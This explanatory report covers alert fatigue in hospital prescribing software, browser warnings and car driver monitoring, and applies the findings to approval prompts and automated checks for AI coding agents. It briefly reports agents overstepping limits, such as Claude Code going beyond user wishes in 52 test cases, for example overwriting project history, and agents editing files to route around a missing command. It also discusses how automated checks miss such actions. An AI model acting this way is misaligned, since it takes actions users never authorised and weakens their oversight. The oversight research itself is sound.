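People may ignore even an accurate warning if they have already seen too many others. Researchers have studied this mostly in hospitals and web browsers, and they have not found a number at which people stop reading. The usefulness of the earlier warnings seems to matter more than their number. Most people heed browser warnings that are almost always right, while doctors dismiss about four in five alerts about drug interactions, many of which are irrelevant. Removing useless warnings is therefore promising, but few studies have checked whether people then read the rest more carefully.

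### Alerts in prescribing software

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software checks the order against the patient's record. It may warn of an interaction with another drug the patient takes, an allergy, or too high a dose. Hospitals call this clinical decision support. The doctor can usually dismiss an alert and carry on, which counts as an override. An AI agent's approval prompts also interrupt people who are busy with something else, usually over something harmless.

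Clinicians have long overridden drug safety alerts at high rates. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025). The most recent systematic review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), includes 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimates an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

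Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs together for years, or the doctor may plan to watch for side effects. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies. In most of them, pharmacists or doctors judged whether overrides were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts it was at least 63.4%, but for interaction alerts it ranged from 0% to 95%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with the share judged inappropriate ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. Judges within the same study mostly agreed, so the spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria.

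A doctor can also appropriately override an alert without reading it. If 90% of alerts are irrelevant, someone who dismisses all of them unread will be right 90% of the time. The reasons doctors give for overriding are little help in telling whether they paid attention. One of the most common is "will monitor", which a doctor who ignored the alert can choose as easily as one who thought about it. Like approval rates for agents, override rates are a poor measure of attention unless researchers also know which warnings mattered.

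### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why people stop responding to alerts. One is overload, where people get so many alerts, and so many useless ones, that they can't pick out those that matter. The other is desensitisation, where people get used to a particular alert. Designers should remove useless alerts if the problem is overload, and could retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

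The study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. Each year, they typically received more than 4,000 reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine) and about 1,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

Each additional reminder a clinician received per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the share they accepted, for example from 20% to 14%. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. For every five percentage points that this share rose, acceptance fell by 10%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, so being busy doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

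Ignoring a repeated alert can be sensible, because a doctor who has already considered an interaction learns nothing new from the same alert a month later. Once clinicians in the study had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and Davis, 2009) also found that clinicians were far less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had taken the drug before.

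To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for several months. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients who came later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is fairly weak evidence against desensitisation, since the study covered only six reminders and the clinicians may already have been numb to reminders in general. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, which found that response rates to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

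The evidence for overload also has weaknesses. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who receive many reminders may have sicker patients and better reasons to put off a routine test. The researchers adjusted for the number of illnesses patients had, but this can't capture every difference. Van der Sijs and colleagues had found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

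Other studies cited by Ancker and colleagues provide more direct evidence of overload. When experts reviewed overrides of interaction alerts, they found that inappropriate overrides were associated only with the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. In a trial of public health messages, the odds that people remembered a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week.

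*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found that nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and collected data at a single point in time, so it does not establish 20 as a limit.

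Timing probably matters too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study appeared at that moment.

The easiest agent prompts to remove are exact repeats. If a user has just allowed an agent to run a project's tests, the software could remember that decision until the task ends, as long as the command and the script it runs haven't changed. That permission would be much narrower than rules that let an agent run any Python program.

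### Browser warnings that people heed

People heed some warnings even when they see them often. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share their data responded to 25.4 million security warnings. The warnings covered malware, phishing, and sites whose identity the browser could not verify from their certificate. Users could leave or click through to the site.

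| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all warnings about malware and phishing were correct, and most users heeded them. Users were much more likely to click through certificate warnings, which often appear because a harmless site is misconfigured. This fits the idea that people respond to how useful past warnings were.

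The large gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings is harder to interpret. Firefox's warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman. But Firefox also saved a user's acceptance of a site's certificate by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone heeds the warning on one site but clicks through it on another, which they visit nine times. In Firefox, they see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same choices lead to ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%.

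Chrome also blocked users from some important sites when their certificates had problems, so its figures left out warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point difference between the browsers. The number of clicks needed to proceed doesn't seem to explain why the browsers differ. Chrome's warnings about malicious software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users clicked through more often.

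Chrome users were also quicker to dismiss the errors they saw most. They clicked through 81.8% of untrusted-issuer warnings, which made up 56% of all certificate warnings, and 57.4% of expired-certificate warnings, which made up 18%. They dealt with about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue. Another possibility is that people expect an untrusted-issuer warning on a site that has always shown one but are surprised by an expired certificate on a site that used to work.

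### Do warnings that change their appearance work better?

Changing how a familiar warning looks might get people to notice it again. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues tested this with brain scans. In an early study, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, then kept falling. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), by the same group, found that warnings that changed their appearance held attention better, both in scans of 25 people and in a test that tracked the mouse movements of 80 people.

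Those experiments did not show whether the effect would last. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Some warnings looked the same every time, while others changed, for example by gaining a symbol, turning red or jiggling. Attention to both kinds fell during each session and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly.

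The scanner study was artificial because participants saw 260 images a day and never had to decide whether to heed a warning. So Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment, in which 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday for three weeks. The researchers had built the app store but told the students it was independent. They told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Students saw about five permission warnings a day, 37% of which included one of these requests.

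At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. Changing the appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline.

The benefit lasted all three weeks, but the experiment can't show how much longer it would have continued. The students with changing warnings also became less careful, by 11 percentage points over the period. At that rate, they would reach 55% after about nine weeks, though this is a rough guess because the decline could level off or speed up. Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so some may have reasonably concluded that the warnings didn't matter.

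Agent users have a harder task than these students, who knew which four requests to reject. A new colour might get a user to look at a command, but it won't help them work out what the command does. Getting them to look still helps, because approval prompts usually keep the same layout while the command inside changes. In another study cited by Vance and colleagues, people clicked through the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its text changed.

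Changing a warning's appearance can also slow users down slightly. In the scanner study, some animations kept people from focusing on the warning until the movement stopped. That delay would become annoying with 100 prompts a day.

### The arithmetic of rare danger

Suppose an agent's user gets 100 approval prompts a day, and one prompt in 2,000 is for a dangerous action. The user will see one about every 20 working days. Like airport baggage screeners looking for weapons, they have to stay alert for something they almost never see.

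The developer could add a detector and show a prompt only when it flags an action. Suppose it flags 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones, which sounds accurate. Over 20 working days, the agent takes about 1,999 safe actions and one dangerous one. The detector flags about 100 of the safe actions, and it has a 90% chance of flagging the dangerous one. The share of its alarms that are right is:

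**0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99.95) = 0.9%**

The user sees about 111 false alarms for every real one. In general, if a share *p* of actions is dangerous, and the detector flags a share *s* of dangerous actions and a share *f* of safe ones, the share of alarms that are real is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When dangerous actions are this rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even a detector that flagged every one would be right in only 1% of its alarms. Reducing false alarms raises that share much more, as the table shows for a detector that still flags 90% of dangerous actions.

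| Safe actions flagged | Alarms in 20 working days | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 21 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 82% |

Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts turn out to be right. A user who did this with the original detector would refuse about one flagged action in 100. They would almost always approve the dangerous action unless they could tell which one it was.

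The detector could still be useful, because it cuts prompts from 100 a day to about five. It misses one dangerous action in ten, so the user has to catch slightly more of the rest to compensate. A user who refused 5% of dangerous actions when they saw every prompt would need to refuse at least 5.6% of the dangerous actions it flags. That improvement seems small. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell by far more than this over a session, although fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

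### Does cutting the number of alerts help?

Several hospitals have tried to reduce the number of alerts, but their results rarely show whether staff paid more attention to the remaining ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts.

The override rate could have fallen without any improvement in attention. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of every 1,000 alerts and accept 70. The hospital then removes 500 alerts that they always override. If they still accept the same 70, the override rate falls from 93% to 86%. To detect better attention, researchers would have to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the hospital removed the others.

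Newer systems use machine learning to decide which alerts to hide. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a model by Lee and colleagues that predicted which alerts clinicians would override with 91% to 96% accuracy. When clinicians override 80% of alerts, though, a program that always predicts an override is right 80% of the time, so the model's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. A more serious problem is that the model learns from clinicians' past choices, including any mistakes. If they routinely ignore an important alert, the model will learn to hide it. Asking doctors which alerts to remove doesn't fully solve this, because they disagree about which removals are safe.

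*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) reports how an AI filter performed in actual use on alerts from 445 patients with heart monitors implanted under the skin. Staff reviewed 4,261 alerts before the hospitals switched the filter on and 2,509 afterwards, a fall of 41%. The filter hid 1,007 alerts, which accounts for less than three fifths of the reduction. The rest came from the monitors producing 745 fewer alerts in the second period. The filter still saved staff a lot of reviewing, but whether it was safe depends on how many of the hidden alerts were signs of a real heart problem.

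There is very little evidence on whether cutting alerts changes how many patients come to harm. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. Another systematic review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven, so it is hard to know how much protection a hospital gives up by removing some of these alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* adds that machine-learning filters have been shown only to be feasible, in single-site studies.

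Removing alerts can also take information away from people who use it. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as doctors did, though still less than 1% of the time. A hospital that removed every alert its doctors ignored might remove some that nurse practitioners act on. Similarly, an agent's new users may need prompts that experienced users find pointless.

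Designers could give people the same information with fewer interruptions. One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue* wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood test results were ready. An agent could likewise ask once about ten related file changes. But a dangerous change is easier to miss in a list of ten, so grouping changes makes most sense when the user can easily undo them.

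Fewer prompts might also encourage offsetting. Users who see five prompts a day instead of 100 may assume that the other 95 actions are safe and start delegating riskier work. With the detector described above, one dangerous action in ten would go ahead without the user seeing it. Developers could estimate this risk by paying people to review a random sample of the actions the detector let through, but they would need a large sample because dangerous actions are rare.

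## How should friction rise with the stakes?

If users read only a few prompts carefully, developers have to choose which actions need a prompt and how much effort approval should take. A simple calculation suggests that prompts for small risks often do more harm than good, because people catch so few harmful actions. Evidence from hospitals gives some support for using stronger warnings for more serious dangers. But in one trial, a very strong warning delayed treatment that patients needed, and an ethics board stopped the trial early.

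### When a prompt is worth showing

A prompt pays for itself when:

**chance the action is harmful × unrecoverable loss × chance the user catches it > cost of interrupting**

Suppose an agent wants to run a command that has a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying $5,000 of work. The expected loss is $5. If the user catches 13.6% of harmful commands, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the prompt saves $0.68 on average. Testers who had answered 50 or more prompts caught only 5%, and at that rate the prompt saves $0.25. If the prompt takes 30 seconds and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, the interruption costs $0.50. The prompt is therefore worth showing at a catch rate of 13.6% but not at 5%, and it breaks even at 10%.

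Only the unrecoverable part of the loss counts. If a backup could restore 90% of the work, the prompt would save less than seven cents even at the higher catch rate. Reversibility classes can help developers estimate how much of the work is recoverable, but not how much it is worth.

Each extra prompt may also make users less careful with later ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points over roughly 50 prompts, or 0.24 points per prompt. If the prompts caused all of that decline and the user still has 50 similar prompts to answer, one more prompt adds $0.60 to the expected losses from the others (50 × $5 × 0.24%). That brings its full cost to $1.10, more than the $0.68 it saves. This estimate is rough, but it shows that a prompt can look worthwhile on its own and still do more harm than good.

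Heavier friction must likewise prevent enough additional harm to cover its additional cost. Suppose that asking a colleague to approve an action costs $10 more than a simple prompt and raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 60%. The extra $10 is worth spending only if the expected loss is above about $22. With a 0.1% chance of harm, at least about $22,000 would have to be at stake.

Developers will rarely know these numbers precisely. The rule also leaves out what is lost when users refuse safe actions, so it makes prompts look somewhat better than they are. Developers can still use it to rule out prompts that would not be worthwhile under any plausible assumptions, such as one for renaming a file that the user can rename back.

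### Scheduling checks to save time

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of when to interrupt a user during a long task. The researchers first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked being able to check only at the end.

Most participants first checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything from that step onwards.

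The scheduling model estimates the total time that different sets of checks would take. For each possible gap between two checks, it adds the time to confirm the work to the expected time to diagnose mistakes and redo the work, which depends on how likely the first mistake is to occur at each step. It then works backwards from the final check to find the schedule that takes the least time overall.

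In one example, an agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance for each of the other three. Once the user verifies the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth, because the last two steps are reliable enough to check together.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Participants took an average of 229 seconds per task with the model's schedule, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the model's schedule. It cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but when the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task take 4.5% longer.

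The average saving would probably be smaller with a reliable agent. Every task in the main comparison contained a mistake, and extra checks on a task without one would only take up time. The model's settings were also based on an agent that would complete only about a third of the tasks without error.

More importantly, the model minimises time rather than harm, so it treats a wrong item in a shopping basket and an email to the wrong person as equally bad if they take equally long to redo. It also assumes that users recognise a mistake whenever they check, which is doubtful given the rates at which they catch agents' mistakes. Zhou and colleagues accept that real losses go beyond time, and suggest that future work examine mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

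Designers may not be able to rely on users' own sense of how often to check an agent's work. Many study participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it.

### Do graded warnings work?

Hospitals have graded warnings by severity for decades. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals whose prescribing software used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one varied the form of its alerts with the severity of the interaction. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the hospital with graded alerts and 10% at the other.

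For the most severe interactions, compliance was 100% at the hospital with graded alerts and 34% at the other. The 100% figure is not evidence that doctors paid attention, because the software used a hard stop that left them no choice. Compliance with moderately severe alerts, 29% against 10%, is more informative, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected it.

Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied what happened when a Boston hospital's drug alerts lost most of their grading by severity. The hospital's old software blocked the most dangerous drug pairs, required a reason for moderately dangerous ones, and showed only a passive notice for the rest. In 2015, the hospital moved to a commercial system in which every alert interrupted the doctor, who could dismiss it without giving a reason.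 Only colour, icons and labels distinguished the levels of severity.

Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and of moderate alerts from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system warned about many more drug pairs, but that can't fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell for pairs that both systems flagged. For example, doctors' acceptance of alerts about taking citalopram with omeprazole fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

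Interrupting alerts had also increased, from about two per 100 orders to 11. The hospital later hid the least severe alerts, which halved the total. Unlike most studies of alert reduction, this one tracked responses to the remaining alerts by severity. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of moderate ones from 6.9% to 9.2%.

Wright and colleagues think the loss of strong grading probably mattered more than the number of alerts. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the new system also showed alerts later in the ordering process and let doctors dismiss several with one click. But the evidence does show that a different colour and label were not enough to make doctors heed the most serious warnings.

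A Baltimore hospital had a similarly small gain when it removed drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Some of that rise may have come from removing alerts that doctors rarely accepted. Acceptance of duplicate-prescription alerts, which the hospital had not changed, stayed at 7.7%.

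### When strong friction does harm

The best evidence on very strong friction comes from a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, which began in August 2006. Researchers tried to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common antibiotic (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). The combination makes dangerous bleeding much more likely. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that it was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

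The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one, the software blocked the second drug and told the clinician that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could bypass the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already normal practice.

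After 57% of the blocks, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the group that relied on pharmacists' phone calls. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, since some pharmacists may have phoned later than that. The block became less effective after the first three months but still outperformed the phone calls at the end.

The ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the first group had not received treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and one critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive measure. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. These four were about one in 13 of the 52 patients in that group whose prescriptions triggered the block.

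The patients' records showed no specific injury from the delays. The trial also didn't establish how many cases of bleeding the block prevented, so its results don't show whether the block did more good than harm. But nobody had expected the problem, and the same board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to leave half the clinicians without the block.

The researchers had targeted a real danger and provided ways around the block, but patients still missed treatment. An agent's safeguards could fail in the same way. Suppose an agent finds a leaked password at night and tries to cancel it, but the software requires approval from a manager who is asleep. Anyone with the password can use it until morning. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a test in which an automated check blocked an agent from stopping a harmful program that was already running.

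Before adding a hard stop, developers should estimate the cost of delay as well as the loss the action could cause. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, blocking it saves $50 on average. But if each unnecessary block costs $100 in delay, and the action is safe 99% of the time, blocking it costs $99 on average, so the hard stop is not worth adding.

### From a notice to a second person

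Developers have options between doing nothing and a hard stop, which differ in how much effort they require from users. The lightest form of friction is a notice, which gives information without interrupting. The Boston hospital's old system used notices for its least severe interactions, but doctors could not respond to them, so their acceptance rate is unknown. When an agent edits a file that has a saved copy, it may not matter much if most users ignore the notice.

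Requiring a click makes users stop, and asking for a reason adds effort, but neither guarantees that they read the warning or think about it. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who overrode an alert about a contraindicated drug pair had to select a reason. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) found that nearly all of these doctors chose "others".

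Requiring users to type the name of whatever the agent is about to delete should help when they have the wrong target in mind. Someone who thinks the agent is deleting "test-db" may notice the mistake when they have to type "customer-db". Typing the name won't help if they know it but don't realise the database is still in use, and users who copy and paste the name may not read it.

The Hokkaido system required more demanding typing. Doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, and enter it before they could continue. After merging repeated alerts, Nasuhara and colleagues counted 170 in a year. Doctors cancelled 59 of the orders (34.7%) and went ahead with the other 111. A later review of patients' records found no reported harm from those 111, so many of the overrides may have been justified. Without a comparison group, we can't know how many of the 59 orders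 a simple click would have stopped. Nasuhara and colleagues think the system is useful for safety but may be too burdensome.

A delay can come before or after approval. If the "approve" button doesn't work for ten seconds, users have time to read the prompt, though they may look at something else instead. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who fixed hidden defects took longer over the task, but this doesn't mean that making people wait would improve their work. A delay after approval has a clearer benefit. Holding an email for a minute before sending it lets the user cancel it if they notice a mistake in time.

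The heaviest form of friction is approval by a second person. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports on a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about one for every 40 reviews. If each review took three minutes, each accepted recommendation would take about two hours of a pharmacist's time. That could be worthwhile for a dangerous prescription, but it would be far too long for most of an agent's actions. Many people who use agents at home also have nobody to ask for approval.

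### How current agents grade actions

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both let routine work go ahead and scrutinize only actions that seem riskier. The table compares Claude Code's auto mode with Codex's "Auto" preset, as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them.

| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with the "Auto" preset |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or editing a project file | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
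| Running a command inside the project | Automated check | Goes ahead in a sandbox |
| Editing a file outside the project | Automated check | Asks the user |
| Running a command that needs the internet | Automated check | Asks the user |

Both products have stricter rules for some actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Codex always asks the user before using a connected tool that the tool's developer has labelled destructive, so this protection depends on the label being correct.

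Codex users can also send many approval requests to an automated reviewer. *Codex CLI Smart Approvals* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the reviewer rates each request as low, medium, high or critical risk. It can approve low-risk actions itself, needs the user's explicit authorisation for high-risk ones, and always refuses critical ones.

Codex's preset relies heavily on where an action takes place, which is only a rough guide to the stakes. A sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but some of what is inside it may be irreplaceable. For example, downloading a public web page would need approval and deleting a week of unsaved work inside the project would not, even though the deletion could be much worse.

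### How grading goes wrong

Software that grades actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up. An agent that must ask the user before making any payment over $100 could make 60 payments of $90 and spend $5,400 without asking. Each step can also look harmless until the last one, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. One remedy is to keep running totals for the whole task, such as the amount spent or the number of files deleted, and ask the user when a total passes a limit.

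The software can also look beyond the wording of a command. Claude Code's check treats a chain of commands as one action and examines any script that the agent writes and then runs. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs a command and records its effects, then an AI reviewer decides whether to keep the result. The reviewer also considers anything the command has set up to happen later, such as the next time the computer starts. This approach works only for effects that the software can contain, so it couldn't undo an email sent during the trial run.

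The software can easily misjudge severity even when it examines the right action. In Anthropic's test, its check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a code submission does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

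An action can also end up in the wrong grade because of the tool the agent uses. Claude Code's automated check does not review edits to project files, but editing a file that controls a live system can do as much damage as running a command. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test in which agents often edited files when the command they expected to use was missing. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

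Experts also disagree about how to classify severity. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear agreement on how many levels drug alerts should have or what to call them. The Baltimore study cites research in which an alert's official severity did not correlate with how many clinicians thought the hospital could safely turn it off. Agent developers should expect similar disagreements, especially about actions whose consequences depend on the user's circumstances.

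Even accurate grading can mislead users who assume that an action without a prompt has been checked. Sometimes nothing has checked it, as with Claude Code's edits to project files. The agent's log could mark each action as "approved by you", "checked automatically" or "not reviewed". There seems to be some demand for this information. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. But a log helps only users who open it, so an unreviewed change that could do serious damage still needs a prompt.

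## Does monitoring a supervisor's attention work?

A prompt is useful only if someone is paying attention to it. Carmakers face a similar problem with cars that steer themselves but still need a watchful driver, and they have tried to solve it by monitoring the driver. Drivers usually respond to the reminders, but many learn to do so while still doing something else. Nobody seems to have established whether the monitoring prevents crashes. Some AI agents have used a simpler form of monitoring, pausing on sensitive websites when the user leaves. This could help with short, risky steps, but it makes little sense for work that takes an agent hours.

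### How a car checks on its driver

With partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. The driver is still responsible for noticing anything the car misses, such as a vehicle stopped in the lane ahead.

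Some systems check only that the driver's hands are on the wheel. A sensor measures the small turning force that hands apply, so it can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it. It also doesn't measure where the driver is looking. Other systems use a camera to estimate this from the driver's eyes and head. A camera can detect someone reading a phone with one hand on the wheel, but it may fail if the driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens.

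If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly forceful warnings. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how BlueCruise does this:

1. After the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds, a warning appears on the instrument display. A chime sounds too, unless the driver is already looking at the display.
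2. If the first warning was silent and the driver still hasn't looked up, the chime follows three seconds later.
3. The sound becomes continuous, and the car adds a warning that the driver can feel.
4. The car brakes to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't see the lane lines.

Some systems, including Autopilot, also lock drivers out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

### How the safeguards rated

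The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, first rated these safeguards in March 2024. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) reports that 11 of the 14 systems tested were rated poor, two marginal and one, on the Lexus LS, acceptable. None was rated good. The table shows how many systems met all the requirements in four of the categories.

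| What the system should do | Systems that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| Detect a covered camera or face, a driver looking down, and hands that are off the wheel or holding something | 0 of 14 |
| Warn in two ways within 10 seconds, then add a third kind of warning or start an emergency slowdown within 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and stay off for the rest of the drive | 1 of 14 |
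| Work only with seat belts fastened and other key safety features on | 3 of 14 |

IIHS expected rapid improvement, because at least one system did well in each category and some of the fixes needed only a software update. But it does not require these safeguards for its main safety awards. IIHS (2026) named the Ford Mustang Mach-E a 2026 Top Safety Pick, although it had rated both of the car's automation systems poor two years earlier. IIHS doesn't seem to have done a second full round of safeguard ratings.

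### How drivers learn to satisfy the reminders

Drivers may respond differently to reminders after a few weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies of this, which the institute ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In one study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot relied only on the steering-wheel sensor, and drivers could stop a reminder by nudging the wheel or using certain controls. Over roughly 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They responded within about three seconds on average, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

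Escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth, and drivers stopped the initial reminders about half a second sooner after the first week. But initial reminders rose by 26%, and drivers spent more of the time around them looking away, doing other things or with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once a reminder stopped. A carmaker that tracked only escalations and response times might miss these changes and conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

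Drivers responded to the reminders faster over time, so this isn't habituation in the usual sense. They had learned that the car required an occasional nudge of the wheel. The study was small and measured attention only during reminders and for ten seconds before and after, so it doesn't show how attentive drivers were the rest of the time. IIHS also found it hard to judge the effect on safety, because the lapses became more frequent but shorter.

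The other study followed 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the car's Pilot Assist system on than when driving unassisted. The researchers split them into three groups by software version. In two groups, distraction with Pilot Assist rose in the second half of the month. People in the third group, who drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

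That result doesn't suggest that the new reminders helped. But the researchers recruited only frequent highway drivers for the third group, so the comparison isn't fair. In an earlier Volvo study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start.

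### An inattentive driver who passed the check

On 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. The Honda's driver died. The Ford had stored data on where its own driver looked in the five seconds before the crash:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
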